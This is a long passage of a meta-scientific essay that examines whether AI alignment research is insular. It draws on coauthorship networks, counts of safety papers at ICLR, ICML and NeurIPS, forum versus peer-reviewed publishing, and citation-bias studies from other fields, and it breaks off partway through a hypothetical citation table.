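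They also compare the 16.9 percent with the 21.5 percent they get after shuffling the labels, but the shuffle seems to have given "safety" and "ethics" labels to mixed authors too. Across all pairs of pure authors, the average chance of connecting within five hops is about 18.6 percent, so shuffling labels among those authors alone should give about that figure. Mixed authors are probably better connected, because many have written more papers, and including them would raise it. If they were included, most of the 4.6-point gap reflects the difference between pure and mixed authors, and less than two points reflect the separation between safety and ethics.

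Overall, the network shows a division between safety and ethics. The division is moderate in the paper network, which has the fewest built-in assumptions. Only weak evidence suggests that the two sides are far apart or barely connected.

### Separate from whom?

These figures don't measure how separate safety researchers are from mainstream machine learning. The network contains only papers on safety and ethics, about 6 percent of those that Roytburg and Miller collected. If a safety researcher had 30 conference papers, 25 of them on ordinary machine learning with mainstream colleagues, the network would include only the other five papers and none of those colleagues. That researcher could look exactly the same as one who has only ever written five safety papers, always with the same friends.

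The omission also affects the comparison with ethics. If a safety author and an ethics author wrote a paper together on image generation, it would not count as a link between them, because it is about neither field.

Safety researchers can have very close ties to the mainstream and still be separated from ethics researchers. *Whose Safety?* classes the machine learning and language-processing conferences as mainstream venues because they host most of the peer-reviewed technical safety work. A researcher active in those conferences might never meet people who work on accountability or discrimination, and the same would be true of many computer vision researchers.

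The data for the missing comparison already exist, since the full set of 102,329 papers would give a coauthorship network of the whole field. An analyst could use papers from 2020 to 2022 to identify alignment researchers, then look at whom they wrote with, on any subject, from 2023 to 2025. Repeating this for a technical speciality of similar size would show whether alignment researchers work with outsiders less often than usual. This method would miss people who don't publish at conferences, who may well be the most insular.

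### Two hundred papers from the canon

*What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller study posted on LessWrong, maps coauthorship within the safety field. Social science doctoral students drew the networks from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, starting with landmark papers and then following forums and prominent researchers. They checked their selection against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, recommendations from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

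More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected group, which the students read as a sign of a densely connected community. In Newman's networks from the 1990s, the largest group contained between 57 percent of authors (in computer science) and 93 percent (in biomedicine). But the 200 papers have at least nine authors on average, against about two in Newman's computer science data, and a single shared author connects everyone on two papers. Choosing papers by prominent researchers also makes shared authors more likely. The figure doesn't measure insularity, because an isolated field and an open one could both be well connected internally.

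The students used the square-root weight for links between individuals. They call it Newman's, but in the example of papers with 5 and 60 authors, it gives the 60-author paper nearly four times as much relative influence as Newman's own weight does.

They also found that researchers with several affiliations hold the network together. These researchers were under 10 percent of authors but over 60 percent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, a measure of how many shortest paths run through a person. Both figures can be right if more than three quarters of the authors have a betweenness of zero, because the 75th percentile is then also zero and the group above it can be much smaller than a quarter of all authors. Without such ties, about 454 of the 1,815 authors would be above the 75th percentile, and 60 percent of that group would be about 272 people, but under 10 percent of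 all authors is at most 181.

This is what we would expect if most authors have only one paper in the corpus, because such authors can't be bridges. They also can't have different affiliations on different papers, so some of the overlap between bridges and people with several affiliations arises because both groups exclude authors with one paper. A comparison among authors with at least two papers would be more informative. The finding is still plausible, because people who move from a university to a company in mid-career, as most of this group did, keep their old coauthors and gain new ones.

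In a second network, the points are institutions. The link between two institutions has a weight of ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors each contributed. Five authors from each give a weight of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. Elite universities were the most central by a measure that rewards links to well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind ranked much lower, although the three had written the most papers. The students conclude that these laboratories are more insular than universities and non-profits.

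This is probably the most relevant result in the study, but it has another possible cause. A paper by authors from 40 universities creates 780 links between institutions, which makes all 40 look central, while a paper written entirely within a laboratory creates none. A few large joint papers could therefore determine the ranking. A more direct measure would be the share of each laboratory's papers with at least one outside author.

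The assortativity of the institutional network was 0.087, which the students take as support for the idea that collaboration across institutions holds the field together. They don't say which attribute they measured. If it was the type of institution, universities, companies and non-profits mix almost at random. For example, if chance would put half of the links between institutions of the same type, the real share would be about 54 percent. If the coefficient instead compares how many links the institutions have, it doesn't measure mixing between types. *Mixing patterns and community structure in networks* found positive values of that kind in all of the social networks it lists, so 0.087 would be unremarkable. The students also describe dense clusters of institutions of the same type, which can easily exist even when the average is low.

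Readers of the post objected mainly to the corpus. One pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another noted that the selection reflected what a few well-known sources treat as canon, whereas some 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers in the corpus. Anna Thieser replied for the team that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks it, which was why they had asked for comments. The team agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check, but feared that selecting papers by keyword would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. They had also considered adding citations, but decided that coauthorship was easier to interpret.

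The reader who raised MATS also objected that fellowship programmes might explain why universities look so central. Suppose a doctoral student from Oxford spends three months on a fellowship with a mentor from Anthropic. If their paper lists only Oxford and Anthropic, the network shows a university working with a company, but not the programme that brought them together. The team accepted that this could be a problem and said they would check how many authors with several affiliations had links to fellowships.

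The objection matters even more for measuring insularity than for ranking universities. Programmes like MATS recruit people into the field, so coauthors at Oxford and Anthropic may belong to the same small community. Their paper would still count as evidence of openness in an institutional network or a tally of employers. To avoid this, an analyst could use the programmes' own lists of papers to record each author's fellowships, and treat two people from the same programme as colleagues whatever their affiliations.

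The work has since moved into academic sociology. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented at a conference in August 2026, describes networks from a hand-picked safety corpus that appears to be the same one. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) had listed an earlier talk by Thieser and Gil Eyal with a very similar title. The paper calls AI safety a "trading zone" between universities, companies, non-profits and governments. It is still unclear whether that makes AI safety unusual, because the study has no other field to compare it with. Thieser said the team wanted to add one and was considering AI capabilities research, another area of computer science, or blockchain mechanism design. Capabilities research would be the most useful choice for measuring insularity, since it depends on many of the same companies and universities.

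## Measuring where alignment research is published

A coauthorship network built from conference papers leaves out researchers who never submit to conferences. Counting work by where it appears can include them, and it also gives some idea of whether outsiders review the work and are likely to see it. A NeurIPS paper has probably had reviewers from outside alignment, and thousands of machine learning researchers might come across it, whereas an Alignment Forum post mostly reaches people who already follow the forum. These are only tendencies, since conference organisers can send a safety paper to other safety researchers and a web post can reach a wide audience.

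### Forum posts and preprints in 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They grouped the texts by similarity into five clusters. Texts in the more theoretical clusters, on the foundations of alignment, human values and AI governance, appeared mainly on the forum. Those in the applied clusters, on agents that learn by trial and error and on tools such as language models, appeared mainly on arXiv. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of the work on foundations.

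The split between theory and applied work is plausible, but the ratio of three posts to one paper is unreliable. The team had extended a 2020 bibliography by hand, and arXiv output seemed to collapse after 2019 while the forum kept growing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find them. It added 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI category, which would change the ratio to about five arXiv papers for every two posts.

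The classifier was trained to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers they cite. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen alignment paper a higher score than a randomly chosen paper from the other group 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirchner and colleagues called that good performance, but with that error rate, many of the 4,621 additions could be ordinary AI papers. We can't tell from these data which outlet carried more alignment research.

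The modest AUC is weak evidence that alignment papers read much like mainstream ones, because the test made the two groups hard to separate. The comparison papers were ones that alignment papers cited, so they tended to share the same topics, and some were probably alignment papers missing from the team's list. The classifier also relied on SPECTER, a program that turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers. SPECTER's developers trained it to give similar numbers to papers that cite each other, which makes the two groups even harder to tell apart. A fairer test would compare alignment papers with random machine learning papers from the same year, then do the same for another speciality.

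### Safety papers at the main conferences

Much more safety work now reaches the main conferences. In 2026, a group of analysts used a language model to identify the AI safety papers among all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Papers on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability went into separate classes.

| Year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers |
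|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

*Whose Safety?* reports a similar rise across ten conferences, from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The two counts are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models and very similar lists of safety topics. But *Whose Safety?* repeated its first screening on a sample with a model from another family, and the two models agreed about 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all.

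They also found that 97.1 percent of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences and only 63 at the three ethics conferences, which they describe as venues that safety research barely enters. But safety authors were not avoiding the ethics conferences, which are small. Those conferences published 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study and 2.9 percent of the safety papers. In 2025, safety made up 5.9 percent of papers at the ethics conferences and 6.4 percent at the others.

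Neither count shows what share of safety research reaches a conference, because both leave out workshops, preprints and forum posts. The breakdown by topic gives some indication of that share.

| Main topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | *Whose Safety?*, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
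| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

The top four topics account for 73 percent of the safety papers in the first count and 78 percent in the second. These topics also have the most obvious uses outside the alignment community. For example, companies need alignment training to make chatbots follow instructions, and researchers were attacking image classifiers long before such chatbots existed.

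The topics with the fewest papers include some that alignment researchers discuss a great deal. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, has 27 papers in eight years, while the largest cluster that Kirchner and colleagues found, on the foundations of alignment, held 988 texts by 2022. The comparison is unfair because a forum post can be a few paragraphs long, but that can't explain the whole gap. Only five papers are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The smallest figures are probably too low, because each paper has only one main topic and a paper on control could easily be counted under monitoring or red-teaming.

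### Papers with ties to the safety community

The analysts who counted the three conferences also checked the safety papers for ties to the organised safety community. They compiled a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for those names, and had a language model check the matches. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed tie. The share fell from 56 percent in 2019 (five of nine papers) to 16 percent in 2026 (150 of 954).

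The nine papers from 2019 are too few to establish a starting point. If the underlying share that year had been one third, five or more of them would still have had a tie about one time in seven. The combined figures for 2019 to 2025 are a more reliable basis for comparison. About 450 of 1,350 papers had a tie, or a third, and the share in 2026 was roughly half that. Papers without a tie accounted for about 85 percent of the growth between 2019 and 2026.

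The list only roughly identifies which of these other authors are outsiders. It includes Google DeepMind, which appears on 107 of the papers, and Mila, a large academic institute in Montreal, though many people at both would not consider themselves part of the alignment community. It would also count a long-time forum member at an unlisted university as an outsider. The analysts estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only from 16 to about 17 percent.

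The acknowledgements also name funders. Of the papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The next most credited philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. As critics say, one donor dominates the philanthropic funding that papers acknowledge. But those 120 papers are only 5 percent of the safety papers at these conferences, and a fifth of those with ties to the community.

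That donor's true reach must be larger, because authors often thank the programme that supported them rather than its funders. An analyst could trace some of this money through the donor's published grants, but that wouldn't show that it influences what people study. To test for influence, the analyst could compare researchers' topics before and after their first grant with those of similar researchers who had no grant, although donors may pick people who were about to change direction anyway.

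### Has the field opened up?

These figures might mean that the alignment community has opened up, with its members now submitting to mainstream conferences and mainstream researchers working on its problems. Or "AI safety" may have become a popular label for work done outside the community, while its core still publishes elsewhere.

The number of papers with ties to the community supports the more optimistic view. It rose thirtyfold in seven years, from five in 2019 to 150, while the total number of accepted papers rose only 4.4-fold. The community's growth probably doesn't explain this. *Methodology*, the notes to a 2025 review of technical safety research, puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, which would make it about 3.6 times as large after seven years. Even if that estimate is far too low and 2019 was an unusually bad year, members of the community seem to publish at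 these conferences much more often than they used to.

The papers' topics suggest that the whole community did not move into the conferences, at least not the people working on theory. If it had, we would expect more than 27 papers on agent foundations. The sharpest rise in safety's share came between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had made language models a major subject throughout machine learning. A classifier could have started labeling many people who worked on attacks or training methods as safety researchers, even if their interests hadn't changed and they had never met anyone from the community.

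We suspect that the empirical side of the community has become less insular and the theoretical side has not, but yearly totals can't confirm this because the set of authors changes from year to year. Following the same people over time would work better. An analyst could list everyone who wrote at least two Alignment Forum posts or safety papers between 2019 and 2021, then find everything they wrote from 2019 onward.

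Suppose this gives 200 people who produced 600 works in the early period, 60 of which (10 percent) were papers at mainstream conferences. If the same people produced 800 works between 2024 and 2026 and 240 (30 percent) were mainstream conference papers, they have moved towards the mainstream. If only 80 (10 percent) were, their publishing habits haven't changed, and the rise in safety papers comes from other people.

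A post, preprint and conference paper about the same result should count once, under the most heavily reviewed version. The list of researchers has to keep people who stopped publishing, or it will favour those with academic careers. Conference output tends to rise with age in any field because senior researchers put their names on their students' papers. The analyst therefore needs a comparison group from another speciality who started at the same time. The analyst should also report results for theorists and experimenters separately.

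A second list would help test whether the label has spread. It would cover the pre-2022 publications of researchers whose 2026 safety papers have no tie to the community. If their old and new abstracts describe much the same work, and only the word "safety" is new, the label has spread. If they used to work on something else and now cite and write with people on the first list, the community has gained new members.

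ICLR makes most submissions public, including those it rejects, so its data could also help show whether alignment researchers avoid the mainstream or are excluded from it. Few submissions from the people on the first list would suggest that they avoid it. Many submissions with an unusually low acceptance rate would suggest that reviewers dislike their work or that the papers are weak.

### How much laboratory and non-profit work is peer reviewed?

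No reliable figure exists for the share of safety work from companies and non-profits that goes through peer review. The nearest figures cover related topics, and they vary widely. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, draws on 50 papers, of which 10 had appeared at peer-reviewed venues and 37 were preprints. For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the figures were 71 journal or conference papers out of 112 studies, and 35 preprints. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.)

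The papers' age explains some of the difference, since 45 of the 50 papers on agents dated from 2024 or later. A preprint may be a paper still waiting for review. For example, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compared research by AI companies and universities, was a preprint until the journal IEEE Access published it in 2026.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) provides a baseline that allows for some of this delay. It found that 43.5 percent of 921 preprints cited in public comments on AI regulation later appeared at a peer-reviewed venue, and it quotes a rate of up to 66 percent for computer science preprints in general. If about half of alignment preprints eventually passed peer review, that rate would be normal.

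Company research is harder to count because each company decides what counts as a publication. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared 59 posts on OpenAI's blog and 86 on Anthropic's with 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Blog posts and papers are different kinds of document, and a reader pointed out that the count had missed many Anthropic safety posts that appear only on a separate alignment blog. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had a similar problem when it mapped companies' safety research. In the discussion of *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a team member explained that they had included Anthropic's informal "Circuit Updates" because the company's website linked to it as a paper.

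Scholarly databases can miss a company's papers entirely. Strauss and colleagues found none from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open index, and had to collect them from the company's website. Yet Anthropic's safety and reliability research was cited far more than that of any of the six American universities in the study. A company can evidently reach a large audience without publishing in journals or at conferences, although citation counts can't show how many of the readers were outsiders.

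The conference analysts named the training programme MATS as the main organisation behind 48 safety papers, and a reader of the coauthorship study in the last section put its total output at about 185 papers. If both numbers are right and cover similar years, a rough estimate is that at least a quarter of MATS papers appeared at one of the three conferences.

A better estimate could start from the 2025 review of technical safety. According to *Methodology*, the review's compilers gathered over 3,000 links from arXiv, the forums, blogs and conference pages, and kept about 700. That list reflects what insiders consider relevant, regardless of venue. An analyst could draw 200 of the papers and posts at random and check in late 2027 how many had passed peer review. If 60 had, the share for the whole list would probably be between 24 and 37 percent.

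### The case for forums and the case for peer review

Forums let researchers publish quickly. *Welcome and FAQ*, the Alignment Forum's introduction for readers, presents immediate publication and ratings by many users as the modern alternative to journals, and calls the ratings "peer review". Forum posts also suit half-finished ideas and arguments that don't fit the format of a conference paper. Anyone can read the posts, and anyone can comment through LessWrong, but a non-member's comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or moderator promotes it.

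The post *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* complained that work on the forum, though open to comment, rarely got feedback as deep as a proper review. The best criticism came from colleagues in private documents, so other readers couldn't see it and newcomers without contacts couldn't get it. The post also named two well-known alignment papers, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Logical Induction*, as hard to place at ordinary venues, and expressed doubt that conference reviewers would examine such work for its relevance to alignment.

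Peer review at least requires a few people to read the whole paper, and it gives outsiders a reason to take the result seriously. It is less clear whether it gives better feedback. One physicist who replied to *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* said the only useful comment he had received from reviewers of his papers was about a typo.

For insularity, it matters more who the reviewers are than how thorough they are. Another reply to *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* welcomed the AI safety keyword that some conferences had added, because authors who published under it would later review under it, and safety papers were then likely to get a neutral or even sympathetic reading. This makes it easier to publish safety papers at mainstream conferences, but it also means that as the field grows, more of its reviewers come from within it. A safety paper at NeurIPS in 2026 may have had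 fewer outside reviewers than one in 2019. NeurIPS keeps reviewers' names confidential, so only the organisers could check.

We could compare forum comments with conference review by using papers that went through both. An analyst could take, say, 100 alignment papers with a forum post and public ICLR reviews, then count how many errors the commenters and reviewers each found and how often each group pointed out earlier work that the authors had missed. If reviewers pointed out missed work far more often, that would support the language-processing researchers who say that people who avoid conferences reinvent old methods. The papers would not be typical, since their authors chose to submit them, but both groups would be assessing the same papers.

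### A journal for alignment

Alignment researchers are starting a peer-reviewed journal, the Alignment Journal. The organisers have begun to invite submissions and plan to open to everyone in October 2026. They mainly want theoretical and conceptual work, and will normally reject benchmark papers, as well as capability evaluations that make no conceptual advance. The journal's scope therefore matches the topics that rarely appear at conferences. The organisers intend to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper, and they write in *An alignment journal coming soon* that they eventually aim to take about a month from submission to publication. They have already tried paid reviews for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper.

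The objection to such a journal is that it could cut alignment research off further. When *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* proposed one, a commenter warned that it would insulate safety research from mainstream AI and do little for authors who wanted academic careers. Another argued that a new journal would lack prestige, and guessed that only about two great papers a year failed to get published elsewhere. That guess looks low given how few foundations papers appear at conferences, unless most of the theory on the forum isn't good enough to publish.

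The alignment journal's organisers say they want to draw heavily on reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, partly to bring alignment closer to the rest of academia. Their senior editors include a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, a reinforcement learning researcher at Stanford, and people who have long posted on the Alignment Forum. Most of the funding comes from donors within AI safety. A reader of *An alignment journal coming soon* said the announcement seemed to be written for LessWrong and might put off other academics. The organisers replied that it was "just how we tend to talk".

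The Alignment Journal will complicate any measure based on venue. If it publishes 50 papers a year that would otherwise have been forum posts, the peer-reviewed share of alignment research will rise, even if every reviewer is a forum regular. An analyst should therefore record both whether a paper was peer reviewed and where its reviewers came from. The journal plans to publish reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper, so it may be one of the few venues where outsiders can check reviewers' backgrounds. If 30 of its first 100 reviewers had never posted on the forum or written with anyone who had, that would be better evidence of outside scrutiny than the number of papers it publishes.

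## Whether an insular structure shows groupthink

A closed network of citations, coauthors and reviewers shows whose work researchers attend to, but not why. Groupthink is one possible reason. In Janis's model, insulation makes groupthink more likely, but a group can be insulated without suffering from it. At least four other causes would produce much the same network, so an analyst needs evidence that distinguishes groupthink from them.

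### Other reasons for a closed network

Specialisation is the most ordinary cause of an insular structure. If it is the only cause, other technical specialities of similar size and age should be just as insular. Alignment researchers should also cite critics of a claim about as readily as its supporters, because both are on topic, whereas under groupthink they would leave the critics out.

A young field has little outside work to cite. If that explains why alignment papers cite insiders more than outsiders, the gap should close once outsiders start to publish on the subject. For example, alignment papers from 2026 should cite outsiders' work on reward hacking about as often as comparable papers by insiders if university teams with no ties to the community wrote 50 good papers on it in 2025. If groupthink were the cause, a gap would remain, and it would be widest for papers with unwelcome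 conclusions.

Outsiders may also have caused the insularity by ignoring alignment researchers or turning them away. If so, alignment papers should cite mainstream work at a normal rate, while mainstream papers rarely cite them back. Groupthink should instead show up in the references of alignment papers, because it affects what a group takes in. The two causes can be hard to separate, though, because Janis counted an outside threat among the conditions for groupthink, and a community that others had dismissed for years might unite defensively.

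Finally, laboratories keep some of their models and results secret. Secrecy should make research on private models much more insular than theory or research on openly available models, even when the same people do both, whereas groupthink would make both insular.

The four alternatives to groupthink concern topics, dates, access or outsiders' behaviour. Only groupthink directly predicts that authors will treat a paper differently because of its conclusion.

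### Do closed communities get more wrong?

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) examines 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. It compares them with LINCS L1000, a large set of experiments performed by robots, and counts a claim as replicated if the experimental results point in the same direction. The directions matched for 55.6 percent of the claims, compared with 50.3 percent expected by chance.

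To study the communities behind the claims, they narrowed the sample to 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results held across different conditions. They then measured centralisation, or how unequally authors shared the papers on a claim. It is low if everyone wrote about the same number, and high if one person coauthored all of them and most others only one. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralised. For example, if the least centralised claims replicated 75 percent of the time, the most centralised would replicate about 52 percent of the time.

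Claims were also more likely to replicate when their papers were more independent of each other. The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims whose papers had the least overlap in authors as for those with the most. The ratio was also 6.3 for overlap in methods, and 5.5 for overlap in references. These measures are correlated, and when Danchev and colleagues put them all into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect. Two papers on the same claim disagreed 11.1 percent of the time if they had no author in common, but only 1.1 percent if they shared one.

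This is good evidence that errors are associated with insular structure, at least in this branch of biomedicine, but groupthink need not be the reason. A team that reuses the same cells and procedures will repeat its own mistakes without any pressure to agree. False claims could also produce the insular structure. If other laboratories tested a false claim, failed to confirm it and published nothing, only its original supporters would still be writing about it. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a theoretical study, shows mathematically that even repeated confirmation is not enough for a community to converge on the truth.

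The study also measured how much a few authors dominate individual claims, not how closed a whole field is. How often alignment researchers cite outsiders doesn't determine how many independent teams test each claim. They could cite only one another and still have ten teams test every important claim. Counting the independent teams behind each prominent alignment result would therefore be useful. An outside group could then rerun perhaps 100 published experiments on open models and check whether results from a single laboratory hold up less often than those from several teams.

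A closed community may also keep new people out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared life-science subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent, still-active researchers with similar subfields whose stars had survived. They defined the subfields by keywords and the wording of titles and abstracts, and avoided citation and coauthorship links, which would have built closure into the definition.

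After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the star published more. The increase averaged 8.6 percent in a 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues. The newcomers came largely from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

The stars don't seem to have used their control of grants or journals to block outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging such a prominent person was enough to deter them. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered the field if the star's old collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders entered where those collaborators formed a tight-knit network or the field had settled on a narrow set of techniques.

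Because a researcher's death rarely depends on the state of the field, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between structure and replication. It shows that dominant figures deter newcomers, but not that those figures were wrong, and the economists warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Alignment research also has no comparable experiment, because prominent people who leave laboratories or change topics choose when to do so, and may do so because the subject has already begun to change.

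### Density inside and isolation from outside

Close contact within a group and lack of contact with outsiders are separate risks. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives a reason to worry about the first. It simulated scientists choosing between two methods without knowing which was better. Each scientist used whichever method looked better so far and learned from the results of the colleagues they were in touch with. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results.

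In a simplified example of how this can happen, ten scientists each try a new method ten times. The old method works 50 percent of the time and the new one works 55 percent of the time, but the scientists don't know the new one is better. Anyone who sees it fail in more than half of the trials whose results they have gives it up for good. If all ten share their results, there is a 13 percent chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 trials succeed. Everyone then abandons the better method, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If nobody shares, each scientist has a 26 percent chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in half a million.

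The drawback of isolation is that about a quarter of the scientists are now wrong and cannot learn from the rest. Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations, where the more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the benefit of sparse contact also depends on the model's settings. In the example, if the new method worked 65 percent of the time instead of 55, the chance of pooled results misleading everyone would fall below one in 1,000. Sparse contact therefore helps mainly when the difference between methods is small and the evidence is noisy. This may well be true of some questions in alignment, but nobody has shown that it is true of the field as a whole.

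Two further models suggest that simple remedies may not work. In Zollman (2010), pressure to conform sometimes makes a group more reliable, and some ways of reducing it don't help. In Zollman (2012), *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, more contact between people who disagree can lead them to both agreement and truth, but not always.

These models suggest that alignment may have benefited from being separate from mainstream machine learning. When most academics dismissed the subject as fringe, a separate community could keep working on an idea that might have died out in one fully connected field. But within that community, a forum where everyone reads the same popular posts is more like the ten scientists who share everything. A misleading early result could mislead all its readers at once, and few outsiders would still be checking because the community is isolated.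 An analyst should therefore report how densely members are linked to each other separately from how rarely they cite outsiders.

### Do authors cite people who disagree?

Publication data come closest to measuring groupthink when they show whether researchers cite their opponents. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) developed a way to measure this for a single claim, that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, extracted their statements about it, and labelled each of the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical.

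Then he compared ten papers that contained original data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or refuted it. The supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to this group, about 50 each, while the critical papers received about two each. The same laboratory had written two of the critical papers, and authors neglected those too, so citation seems to have depended on the finding rather than on who reported it. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data.

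Greenberg identified several ways in which the claim gained support without new evidence:

- **Amplification.** Authors cited reviews and other papers that had no data of their own. Of all the chains of citations supporting the claim, 95 percent ran through four reviews by one research group, so someone who relied on reviews could easily miss the critical results.
- **Diversion.** Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.
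- **Transmutation.** Some authors had suggested that the protein might build up before other damage appeared. Later papers cited them for this as an established fact.

He also built a simulated network in which every supportive statement cited the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the network's authorities, the papers that a search-engine-style algorithm rates most influential.

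Greenberg proposes that this pattern, which looks like groupthink, is an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over what they know themselves because doing so seems to their advantage. He adds that many authors may not have known about the critical data. Neither explanation requires a close-knit group or pressure on dissenters. Much of the imbalance may also come from one laboratory citing itself, since it wrote seven of the eight papers through which almost all the citation chains passed.

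Even a person working alone can leave out contrary evidence. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls giving talks for a year or two about twin studies of language disorders without mentioning one whose results conflicted with the rest. She knew the study well and had collaborated with its authors, but had trouble remembering results that didn't fit her view.

Researchers have since applied Greenberg's method elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. A paper questioning whether the operation works received only two citations. But people may be most inclined to run this analysis on claims they already doubt, so these cases can't show how often critical papers are neglected.

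The salt controversy is a better model for a field with a real dispute. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, collected 269 reports on whether eating less salt prevents heart disease, strokes or deaths across a population. Two of them classified the reports by conclusion and found that 54 percent supported the idea, 33 percent contradicted it and 13 percent were inconclusive. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high when both reached the same conclusion, after allowing for each report's age, type and journal.

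The description of the researchers as divided into two silos seems too strong for an odds ratio of 1.51. If supportive reports cited at random, 54 percent of their citations would go to other supportive reports. A preference of this size raises that to only about 64 percent, so more than a third would still go to opposing or inconclusive reports.

Their data on systematic reviews, which are supposed to gather all the relevant studies, are stronger evidence. Reviews that favoured cutting salt included 43.7 percent of the supportive studies, while other reviews included 23.0 percent. Reviews that reached the opposite conclusion included 41.5 percent of the contradictory studies, compared with 14.4 percent for the others. Reviewers may have picked studies that suited their views, or their choice of studies may have led them to their conclusions.

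Trinquart and colleagues also report a coauthorship index of −0.67, which means about 83 percent of coauthor links joined people on the same side. This is almost exactly the level of homophily found in AI safety and AI ethics, and part of it is built in for the same reason.

The study doesn't record whether a citation was friendly or hostile, and its authors say that self-citation may explain part of the pattern. In a commentary, Neal (2016) also objected that the two sides are not equally reasonable, because the evidence strongly favours reducing salt. He chairs the Australian division of a group that campaigns on salt, so he is hardly neutral, but his logic is sound, since good researchers should cite a mistaken paper less often. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, which compares citations to 224 climate scientists and 224 contrarians,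 illustrates that a neglected minority may be wrong.

### Testing a disputed alignment claim

The same method would work for a claim such as "AI systems trained with current methods will tend to seek power". The analyst would first collect every paper and forum post, by insiders and outsiders, that argues for or against it. Two people would then read each work with the authors' names removed and code it as supportive, contradictory or inconclusive. They should base the code on the main text, because abstracts often overstate a conclusion and many posts have no abstract.

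The table shows what an analyst might find in a made-up set of 150 works, of which 90 are supportive, 45 contradictory and 15 inconclusive. It leaves out self-citations.

| Citing works | To supportive works | To contradictory works | To inconclusive works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive: actual | 480 | 72 | 48 | 600 |
| Supportive: by chance | 360 | 180 | 60 | 600 |
| Contradictory: actual | 125 | 105 | 20 | 250 |
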